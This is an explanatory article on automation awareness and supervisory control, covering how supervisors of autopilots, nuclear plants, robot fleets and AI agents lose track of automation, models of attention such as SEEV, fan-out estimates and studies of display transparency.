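# Automation awareness: keeping human supervisors informed at a cost in attention they can afford

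## What automation awareness is and how supervisors lose it

Automation awareness is a person's knowledge of what an automated system is doing, what that means for the task, and what the system is likely to do next. The idea applies to pilots who watch an autopilot, operators in nuclear control rooms and, more recently, people who hand long tasks to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out many steps with software tools. In all these settings, the supervisor no longer does the task by hand but is still responsible for the result, and has to know the automation well enough to step in when it goes wrong. Keeping up that knowledge takes attention, which the supervisor also needs for other work.

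### Supervisory control

Researchers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, compares it to managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff.

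The supervisor's work follows a cycle of five steps. Planning means deciding what the computer should control and when it should stop. Instructing means programming that plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments to its settings. Intervening means breaking into the automatic control, for instance to stop a task or deal with an emergency. Learning means taking from experience whatever will improve the next plan. These steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Adjustments during monitoring happen at very short intervals, while lessons reach planning only at long ones. In a later list in *Automation*, Sheridan added diagnosing between monitoring and intervening, which is useful because a supervisor who can see that something is wrong may not know what it is.

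Sheridan and Hennessy did not expect supervisors to know everything, because nobody can be aware of every event in a complex system that acts partly on its own. Even a person who had all the relevant information might be unable to weigh it. Layered control adds to the difficulty because activity at one level tends to be hidden from the others. This is efficient in normal operation but makes it very hard to work out the state of the system during a fault.

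### From situation awareness to automation awareness

The broader concept behind automation awareness is situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting how it will develop. Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness.

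*Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen, 2013) applied the three levels to the automation itself. Suppose an autopilot is holding a plane straight while one engine slowly loses power. At the first level, the pilot notices that the control wheel has turned to one side. At the second, the pilot understands that the autopilot is correcting for something. At the third, the pilot foresees that the autopilot will eventually be unable to correct any further. A pilot could know the plane's altitude, speed and position and still lack all three levels of awareness of the autopilot.

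Laitio and colleagues, who worked with VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, describe automation awareness as a continuous process, and say that good awareness should show in an operator's ability to act on the automation when the situation requires it. In *Assessment of automation awareness* (2015), Karvonen and colleagues at VTT similarly define awareness as a conception of the automation's state that enables the user to observe, control and anticipate the events the automation causes. An operator who could recite the status of every controller, but could not tell which one to override, would not meet either condition.

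According to Laitio (2013), in *User interface solutions for supporting operators' automation awareness in nuclear power plant*, operators have enough automation awareness when they understand the automation, have the skill to interact with it and are willing to cooperate with it, to a degree that leads to safe and efficient operation in all situations. Willingness affects how operators spend their time. Sheridan and Hennessy had already pointed out that an operator who distrusts the automation, rightly or wrongly, may spend much additional time checking its low-level functions.

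In *Automation awareness user interface study* (2014), VTT researchers tried out these ideas on a simulated emergency diesel generator. Twelve workers from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland went through normal and faulty versions of the generator's periodic test, then gave interviews and filled in a questionnaire on automation awareness. The researchers concluded that display quality contributes significantly to awareness, alongside experience and training. The study gives a reason to take displays seriously, but it had only 12 participants and used a questionnaire written for it, so it doesn't give a good estimate of how much displays help.

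### Awareness that a supervisor can afford

Nuclear operators look after one plant, whereas the system described in *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System* (Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002) was meant to let one person control teams of up to thirty unmanned combat aircraft. The work was part of a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Dozens of parameters might change thousands of times during a mission. Whitlow and colleagues saw no sense in having a supervisor continuously follow altitude and heading for more than one or two aircraft, because that would take effort away from things people do better, such as watching for risks or detecting enemy deception.

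They concluded that complete awareness would create too much workload, meaning it would take up too much of the supervisor's mental capacity. They aimed instead for adequate awareness, which depends on the phase of the mission and the supervisor's role. Adequate awareness covers what the supervisor needs for current and upcoming tasks, plus a general picture of how the mission is going. A supervisor who delegates a task still needs to know about its progress and success, but not the details of its execution.

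Both groups want awareness that a person can act on. Whitlow and colleagues call this "actionable", meaning that the supervisor can connect what the automation is doing with the options open now and later. The groups differ in how they treat the attention this demands. VTT includes keeping workload down among the requirements for a good interface, but Laitio's standard of sufficiency covers all situations and sets no limit on the effort needed to reach it. That may suit a trained crew running a single plant, but it looks unattainable for one person supervising thirty aircraft. Whitlow and colleagues make the demand on attention part of their definition.

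This changes how a designer should judge feedback. It is not enough that the information is available and accurate. The designer also has to ask how much mental effort the supervisor must spend to stay aware with its help, and a complete and truthful display can fail that test. Whitlow and colleagues propose four measures:

- Abstracted status: the display summarises the system's state at the level at which the supervisor works, for instance whether a mission goal is on track, so that the supervisor need not assemble it from raw readings.
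- Confirmation of input: the system shows how it understood an instruction, which is more than an acknowledgement that the instruction arrived.
- Salient mode transitions: a change of mode, that is, of the set of rules the system is following, is hard to miss.
- Preview: the supervisor can see what the automation is going to do before it does it.

At least part of this list comes from *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Woods and Sarter, 1997), a study of pilots' experience with the Airbus A320. The 2002 paper is a design proposal, which Whitlow and colleagues call their vision. They report no experiment, so the paper doesn't test their claim that many of the elements would add value on their own.

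### How supervisors fall out of the loop

Someone who controls a machine by hand compares its state with the desired one, makes a correction and sees the effect, so they get feedback as part of the job. Automation takes over the correcting and leaves the person to watch. Researchers call this person out of the loop. The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in performance when the person suddenly has to take control again.

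In the classic account of this problem, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation may expand the human operator's problems rather than eliminate them, at least where the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point for supervisors, arguing that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced, and that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for. Whitlow and colleagues partly blame designers, who tend to automate as much as they technically can and leave people to monitor passively, a role that suits them badly.

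On flight decks, the loss of awareness often becomes apparent through an automation surprise, when the automation does something its supervisor did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. They found the risk of a surprise greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model of how the system works in different situations has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Training does not reliably close those gaps. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots learned a basic set of modes in the course and picked up the rest while flying passengers.

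Their most troubling observation was that crews generally noticed the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays that showed the automation's state. By then there may be too little time to recover, as happened in a few accidents. Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) contrasts an explanation based on the individual pilot's cognition with one based on how people make sense of events.

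Woods and Sarter use the term observability for the mental work needed to extract meaning from the data on display. A flight deck can present all the relevant data and still have low observability if the crew must work hard to interpret it. Whitlow and colleagues worried about a similar burden. Crews need to monitor and communicate more as trouble grows or the pace picks up, so an interface that is hard to read tends to take the most effort when they have little to spare.

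### Norman's case against silent automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (published by the Royal Society in 1990), Norman (1989) argued that automation did harm mainly because its designers left out continual feedback and interaction. In Norman's view, concluding that supervisors need less automation to stay aware misread the evidence.

Two of Norman's cases involve autopilots. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 gradually lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In the other case, an autopilot was quietly correcting for a fuel leak that had left the plane about 2,000 pounds out of balance. That crew caught the problem because the second officer mentioned an odd fuel gauge reading. He did not know what it meant, but his remark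 led the captain to look around and see that the control wheel was turned to the right.

The third case, which involved no automation, is a commuter plane that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied, so the silence did not alarm him. Norman asks the reader to imagine the two autopilot flights with a first officer at the controls instead. A first officer who had to keep correcting more and more would probably have said so, and the captain would have started looking for a reason.

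The Cape Cod crash shows that a partner who gives no feedback is dangerous even when that partner is human, but not that feedback would solve automation's problems. Norman acknowledged that good feedback is hard to design. In both autopilot cases, the autopilot turned the control wheel, so the information was available to the crew. When Norman helped re-enact the fuel leak informally in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, although he had read the accident report. A programmer could easily write a warning for that one fault, but Norman saw no general solution that would cover the next, slightly different one. He thought existing attempts irritated people as much as they informed them.

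Norman also argued that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer whose job is to make a device perform some function has finished when the device performs it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's human factors design standard, has since stated that an automated system should give users sufficient information about its operating mode, intent, function and output. It is difficult to decide how much information is sufficient, as it was for VTT and for Whitlow and colleagues.

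### What happens as automation takes on more

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tests part of this dispute. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1.

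| Outcome | Experiments with data | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the automation breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. The results for workload and awareness are less certain. Six experiments found lower workload with more automation, but two found clearly higher workload and four found no relation. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Some experiments also inferred awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the automation, so those scores overlap with performance. The correlations are based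 on rankings of statistically significant differences, so they show how consistent an effect is but little about its size.

The strongest result came from six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In these experiments, the correlation between automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. This was an after-the-fact comparison of a few studies, most of them with students as participants, but the result has a plausible explanation. People have to keep track of the situation to choose actions themselves, and they lose that reason to keep track when the machine chooses for them.

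This doesn't refute Norman, but it makes better feedback seem less like a complete solution. If poor feedback were the whole problem, performance should suffer less from automation failures when displays are better. The researchers looked for this pattern across the experiments and did not find it, though they had too few studies to rule it out. Norman later put more weight on complacency. He argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors who have watched it work for hundreds or thousands of hours come to expect it to keep working.

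Automation cannot hand every choice back to someone supervising many machines, because one person cannot pick each manoeuvre for thirty aircraft in time. Whitlow and colleagues accepted that when events moved too fast for a person to decide, the automation would act first and inform the supervisor afterwards. But they still wanted the supervisor to take an active part in the work, partly because doing so helps people build a mental model of the automation. They expected the system to sometimes perform somewhat worse as a result, but thought the safer long-term performance would justify it.

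## Estimating how much attention monitoring takes

To judge whether a supervisor has enough attention to monitor a display, a designer needs to estimate how much attention each look takes and how often the work requires one. Rough estimates are enough to show whether one person could supervise three machines or thirty, and which part of the work takes the most time.

### What one look costs

Monitoring a display takes more attention than just reading it. Suppose an operator supervises delivery robots from a control room and answers customers' messages in between. When a robot stops, the operator must notice the change, find that robot on the screen and read its status, perhaps "path blocked". The operator then has to work out whether the blockage is brief, like a parked van, or lasting, like a closed street. The operator must also consider how it affects the plan, because the parcel is due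 in ten minutes and a second robot is heading for the same street. Afterwards, the operator returns to a half-written message and tries to remember the rest of it.

People can fail to notice an event at all. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 flight simulator studies of unexpected events, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 48% of the events that were the first surprise in an experiment, and 29% of later ones. The improvement came from events outside the window, where the miss rate fell from 50% to 23%. The miss rate for events on the cockpit displays stayed at 41%.

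How much attention it takes to interpret a message depends on what the person is already thinking about. Adams and Pew (1990), in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, borrowed a theory of how people understand text. In this theory, a reader focuses on a few items at a time and can easily recall the rest of the current situation, but needs effort or a strong cue to recall anything else. By analogy, a pilot following the glide path down to a runway readily notices a change in the glide path indicator. The pilot understands a change in engine noise fairly quickly, because it relates to landing, but is poorly prepared for an unrelated radio message just before touchdown. If the analogy holds, the attention needed to interpret the same message can vary from moment to moment.

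A crash at Detroit shows how dangerous it can be when a crew fails to return to an interrupted task. As Adams and Pew recount, air traffic control interrupted the crew's pre-flight checklist before they had verified the flaps. The crew then had to deal with a change of runway, confusion about the taxiway and late weather information. They never went back to the missing item and took off without lowering the flaps.

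Adams and Pew concluded that acquiring awareness is part of a crew's workload, so even a complete display can demand too much attention if the supervisor has to search and compare to make sense of it.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) built two displays of the schedules of four simulated unmanned aircraft. One was a table of times, and the other showed the same information as coloured timelines. Operators had to cross-check many table entries to find out whether two aircraft would need attention at once, but they could see the overlap on the timelines. Even so, operators using the timelines did not deal with aircraft measurably faster. Only three people used each display, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

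A display can also show too much and still leave out essential information. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, hundreds of alarms and warnings went off within a very short time, as Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan recount in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The operators coped by focusing on a few wrong explanations and ignoring some of the evidence against them. No instrument showed the coolant level in the reactor core, the information they needed most.

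### Where supervisors look

The SEEV model estimates how likely a person is to look at a particular place. Its name comes from its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates human operators. They give the formula as

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

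An AOI is an area of interest, such as one instrument or one window. The capital letters on the right describe the display and its surroundings. The small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person's attention. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking.

| Term | What it describes | How Gore and colleagues score it | Use for a designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | How much an event stands out | From 1 for a change without added brightness to 4 for repeated flashing | Reserve strong signals for events that need action |
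| Effort (EF) | How far the gaze must move | Angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1 | Place information that people compare close together |
| Expectancy (EX) | How often the information changes | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1 | Assume that people will neglect a display that rarely changes |
| Value (V) | How much the information matters to current tasks | Importance of each task times the display's relevance to it, added up | Check that the most important tasks have displays within easy view |

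In an example of the value term, a pilot has to avoid collisions (importance 0.8) and maintain speed and heading (importance 0.2). The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display has a relevance of 0 to the first task and 0.4 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

The result is best read as a score for ranking places, since a salience of 4 can push it above 1, the maximum for a probability. Only expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere, because a salient flashing light may be trivial and a distant instrument that takes effort to check may be vital. The designer's job is therefore to make the important things easy to see. The hardest case is an important event that almost never happens and is shown on a display off to one side. Expectancy is low and effort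 is high, so little except the event's value draws the supervisor there. Reliable automation produces many such cases because its failures are rare.

The model has done well in tests on pilots. Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek found a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and the way pilots distributed their attention across an automated 747 cockpit. In a simpler simulation, an extended version predicted differences in how quickly and accurately pilots noticed critical events on the mode display, with correlations above 0.95. The correlation with pooled miss rates for unexpected events was lower, at 0.73. These correlations are good enough to compare layouts and find the display people are likely to neglect, but they do not mean that a designer can predict exactly when a particular supervisor will look.

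### How often a signal needs a look

Expectancy comes from experiments by John Senders in the 1950s and 1960s. Participants watched a panel of dials and reported whenever a pointer passed a set angle. Each pointer had its own bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement. Senders argued that people look at dials in proportion to their bandwidth. He based this on the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, under which reconstructing a signal accurately requires sampling it at no less than twice its bandwidth. A quantity whose fastest swings take ten minutes therefore needs checking at least every five minutes.

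The six dials in one version had bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second. A supervisor who checked each dial at twice its bandwidth would look at the slowest about every 17 seconds and the fastest about once a second. All six together would require 2.4 looks a second, leaving little time for anything else.

People look more often at faster dials, but the increase is smaller than the theorem requires. For each extra cycle per second of bandwidth, Senders's participants made about 0.64 more looks per second, rather than the required 2. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the experiment with modern eye tracking and found an increase of 0.61. Participants only had to notice when a pointer crossed a mark, which may take fewer looks than following its whole movement.

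People monitoring dials use peripheral vision as well as learned expectations to decide where to look. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, had 33 students watch six dials, half the time through a small window that moved with their gaze and hid everything else. Without peripheral vision, the students did not distribute their attention effectively. With the full view, they could apparently notice a fast-moving pointer without looking directly at it. A supervisor who must open a separate page to see each machine's status cannot use peripheral vision in this way.

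The bandwidth that matters to a designer is that of the displayed quantity. A delivery robot's wheel speed changes every second, but its expected arrival time usually drifts slowly. An operator can therefore check the arrival time much less often than the wheel speed, which supports the abstracted status that Whitlow and colleagues proposed. However, sampling works poorly for sudden faults. A robot that tips over gives no gradual warning, and an operator who checks every five minutes may learn of it almost five minutes late. Such faults need a signal that brings the operator to the display.

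### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can control effectively. A simple estimate needs only two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person must spend to bring it back to that level. The estimate is

FO = NT/IT + 1

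While one machine runs alone, the person has time to attend to NT/IT others, so they can supervise NT/IT + 1 machines in total. Suppose each delivery robot can run for 240 seconds before it needs help (NT), and helping it takes 30 seconds (IT). The operator can then supervise 240/30 + 1 = 9 robots. Helping all nine takes 270 seconds, by which time the first needs help again.

That schedule leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, nine robots are too many even if every request arrives on schedule, and six would be the limit.

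Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested a closely related formula with simulated robots that searched a maze. They replaced neglect time with activity time, the period in which a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. Groups of eight people competed for prizes with 18 robots available. In a dense maze, they kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a path around them. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1, so the same robot's fan-out can vary greatly with its environment.

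When Olsen and Wood cut the screen resolution so that people had to scroll around the maze, their measure of interaction effort rose by 25% to 46%, depending on the robot. They divided interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part when one person had several robots, so just saving the operator a few clicks is unlikely to raise fan-out much.

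They also found that neglect time is easy to overestimate. They had first measured it by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. In practice, people redirected the robot early when they saw trouble coming, and gave it shorter tasks when they did not trust it to solve small problems. A supervisor may therefore be willing to leave a machine alone for much less time than its manufacturer says it can run.

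### Time lost in queues and to late noticing

The simple formula assumes that the operator attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that machines spend waiting:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1, where WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

WTQ is the time a machine waits in a queue while the operator deals with another. WTSA is the time lost because the operator has not noticed that a machine needs help (SA stands for situation awareness). The Σ signs show sums over all waits of each kind. IT includes the operator's decision time.

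If each delivery robot waits 20 seconds in a queue and another 10 because the operator notices late, the estimate falls from nine robots to 240/(30 + 20 + 10) + 1 = 240/60 + 1 = 5. The operator is then busy for only 150 seconds in every 300, but even with this idle time cannot take on more robots without letting some fall below the acceptable level.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits while 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. In the harder sessions, including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. Late noticing was the largest source of delay. It accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, where waiting included the time operators took to decide. These figures may be too high, because the researchers counted late noticing whenever an aircraft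 needed help and the operator was doing nothing, even if the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it.

One support tool, which highlighted coming periods of high workload and recommended schedule changes, seems to have made things worse. Operators with this tool fixated on perfecting the schedule, and in the harder sessions they lost track of the aircraft and let long queues build up. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators did better with this version, but late noticing and queues still lowered the estimated capacity by 36%.

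The formula also lets a designer compare possible improvements. The changes below are invented and start from the five-robot case.

| Design change | Term it affects | Calculation | Estimated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots get past more obstacles alone | Neglect time rises from 240 to 480 s | 480/60 + 1 | 9 |
| Display opens on the cause and a suggested fix | Interaction time falls from 30 to 15 s | 240/45 + 1 | 6.3 |
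| Robots hold back requests that can wait | Queueing falls from 20 to 10 s | 240/50 + 1 | 5.8 |
| A clear alert marks each stopped robot | Late noticing falls from 10 to 0 s | 240/50 + 1 | 5.8 |
| The alert comes with a long report | Late noticing falls to 0 s, but interaction time rises to 45 s | 240/65 + 1 | 4.7 |

In the last row, the operator notices every problem immediately and has more information about it, but can supervise fewer robots than before because the extra reading takes more time than the alert saves.

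Changing one term at a time is a simplification, because the terms affect one another. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* that waits caused by lapses of attention grew longer as operators got busier. A simulation that included this relation matched their data more closely. In the delivery example, waits measured with five robots would probably underestimate the waits with nine, so they would need to be measured again for a larger fleet.

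The formula also assumes that the machines are alike and independent. An average over the fleet can hide a robot that needs much more attention than the others. Suppose one robot works in a crowded market and needs help after 60 seconds, while the others run for 240. Ignoring waits, an ordinary robot takes 30 of every 270 seconds of the operator's time, or 11%. The one in the market takes 30 of every 90, or 33%, as much as three ordinary robots.

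Simultaneous faults can cause much longer waits. If a network failure stops all five robots at once, and each takes 30 seconds to restart, the last one waits two minutes before the operator gets to it. The average queue of 20 seconds is a poor guide to such moments, which may matter most for safety. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction. A designer could use it to rule out a fleet that is clearly too large, then simulate the worst combination of faults for a fleet within the limit.

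### What people miss while they watch

Fan-out measures the time a supervisor spends on a machine, but not what the supervisor misses in that time. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this with people who supervised a single AI agent, OpenAI's Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser. Each test website contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates the user, such as a ticked box that consents to data sharing. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of the agent doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it if they disagreed. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions.

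In ten of the 16 tasks, the manipulation was avoided more often in supervised runs than when people worked alone. It was avoided equally often in four tasks and less often in two. The paper's text reports 14 improved tasks, which does not match its own figures. For pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% with supervision. The agent itself may explain part of the improvement, since the researchers chose it because it did best in an earlier test. Participants also often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided a manipulation without recognising it.

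Participants seem to have noticed less of the page when they supervised the agent. They said they had noticed no dark pattern after 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. With 22 people, this difference could easily be chance, but the interviews suggest how it might arise. Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Supervisors may therefore follow an agent closely and still be unable to judge its choice, because they never saw the alternatives.

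The display made monitoring harder. Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which is the interpretation effort described at the start of this section. Tang and colleagues argue that this guessing took attention away from the page itself. Because participants watched recordings, the study cannot show whether people who could redirect the agent would have looked around more.

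Supervisors also differ in what draws their attention. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of people watching two robots on six video feeds, three per robot. Participants then replayed some of the moments when their gaze had moved and explained why. Some patterns were shared by several people; others varied with the person and the scenario. The researchers want to use such records to adjust robots' behaviour to each operator, so that a robot doing something trivial does not distract from one doing something risky. Two robots are far fewer than a working fleet, but the variation is a reason not to base a staffing estimate on one or two practised operators.

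### Too little to do

Attention also suffers when a supervisor has too little work. In 1948, Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for rare signals, in a task modelled on wartime radar work, detected fewer the longer they watched, despite instructions and motivation to do well. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), a literature survey, describes thousands of later reports on the difficulty of sustained attention. It also covers a theory by Young and Stanton that the capacity for attention shrinks when demands are low. If they are right, a supervisor has less attention available to deal with a fault after a quiet hour.

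Cummings and colleagues draw performance as a curve that peaks at moderate workload and falls on both sides. Their evidence is mainly for the decline at high workload. In a missile-control simulation, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse when operators had 16 missiles than when they had 8 or 12.

This complicates the advice to raise neglect time. In the delivery example, if the robots ran for 480 seconds on their own, an operator with five of them would be busy only 28% of the time. Late noticing might then increase and cancel part of the gain. With nine such robots, the operator would be busy half the time, but the queues would probably grow.

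Another remedy is to give the person some of the work back. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that the driving survey covers, people monitored automation better after it had temporarily returned control to them. The timing of these handovers matters. When Scallen, Hancock and Duley alternated manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, participants performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder. In a driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues, fixed, predictable intervals worked better than handing control back whenever drivers had looked away from the road for too long.

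Reviewing an AI system's work after the fact can be dull even in small amounts. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues attribute this to how the oversight was organised, because there was no regular process for using the tutors' corrections to change the assistant's behaviour, and a better interface could not provide one.

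## Choosing what to show and how much of it

Every item on a display takes attention to read, so a designer has to decide which items are worth showing. One way is to keep only the information that could change one of the supervisor's decisions. Another is to show standard kinds of information about the automation, such as its state, its reasons and its predictions. Researchers have tested the second approach in many experiments, mostly by adding information and checking whether people supervised better.

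### Selecting information by decision

In the first approach, the designer lists the decisions the supervisor makes in each phase of the work, writes down the information each decision needs, and drops any item that would change none of them. To test an item, the designer can imagine it showing two very different values. If the supervisor would do the same thing in both cases, the item can be left out.

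Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to pay 200 supplier invoices by Friday. The analysis might look like this:

| Phase | Decision | What the decision needs | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Let the agent begin? | Number of invoices, total sum, account, spending limit | How the agent opens and reads each file |
| Routine payment | Let it continue? | Share of invoices paid, money left, anything that endangers the deadline | Pages visited, successful matches between invoices and orders |
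| A doubtful invoice | Pay, refuse or ask the supplier? | The amount, the mismatch with the order, the agent's proposal and its reason | Details of other invoices |
| The end | Accept the result? | Unpaid invoices, payments outside the usual pattern | Time spent on each invoice |

Whitlow and colleagues sorted the information for their aircraft supervisor into three similar classes. The first is the status of the goals and any threat to the plan, which for the invoices means the share paid and the risk of missing the deadline. The second is what the current phase requires, such as the mismatch on a doubtful invoice. The third is whatever the supervisor asks for.

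Their rule on delegation, that someone who hands over a task still needs to know its progress but not its details, explains much of the right-hand column. The bookkeeper has delegated the matching of invoices to orders, so a list of successful matches is a detail. But if the agent breaks down and the bookkeeper has to finish by hand, that list shows where to start. The designer should keep it available without always displaying it.

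The obvious weakness of this procedure is that nobody can list every decision in advance. A designer of the China Airlines 747, for example, could have reasoned that pilots don't need to know about an autopilot's corrections while it is holding the plane straight. One safeguard is to treat "should I take over?" as a decision in every phase and to identify what would show that the answer is changing. For an autopilot, that might be how much more it can correct. A failing engine and a fuel imbalance would both reduce this margin, so one indicator could warn pilots of faults that the designer never thought of.

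### The three-level transparency model

Many researchers start instead from a general list of what a system should reveal about itself. The best known is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues adapted from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and published in 2014. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes what each level contains. The examples here are of a program that plans routes for a military convoy.

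- Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and its plans: the convoy is on the main road, and the program proposes to turn north.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan, including the limits and opportunities that the surroundings present: there may be a bomb on the main road.
- Level 3 is what the system expects to happen, and how uncertain that is: the northern route will probably add ten minutes.

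These levels leave out who is responsible for which task. In an earlier model, Lyons also wanted the person and the robot to share an understanding of this (Bhaskara, 2017, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*). A supervisor who knows all of the program's reasons can still wrongly assume that the program is monitoring the fuel.

SAT works well as a checklist, but designers can't use it to determine how useful each level is to a particular supervisor. The bookkeeper needs a reason when the agent questions an invoice, but has little use for one while routine payments go through. Experiments based on the model usually add the levels cumulatively, so the fullest display has both a new kind of information and more to read. If people do worse with it, either could be the cause.

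Boyce and colleagues had 45 college students monitor a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. Another also saw which areas would help or hinder it, and a third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in awareness or workload, although with 45 people split three ways the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

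The word "transparency" can mislead, because engineers in some fields use it for the opposite design. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish "seeing into" automation, where its workings are visible, from "seeing through" it, where it works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. They place MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, in the second category. Emails between the developers and the regulator show that this was deliberate, and Skraaning and colleagues treat the fatal 737 MAX accidents as a failure of that design. All the experiments below concern seeing into automation.

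### Benefits of seeing more

Most of the evidence favours showing more than the system's current state. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 controlled experiments. They found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it and could intervene. They did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored. Results also varied with the task, the type of system and how closely designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

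In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, a later experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship navigators interpreted the output of an automatic system that avoids collisions and groundings. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More information improved their awareness without raising their workload, and it cancelled the effect of complex traffic on how well they understood the situation. But they took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning, so van de Merwe and colleagues advise care where time is short.

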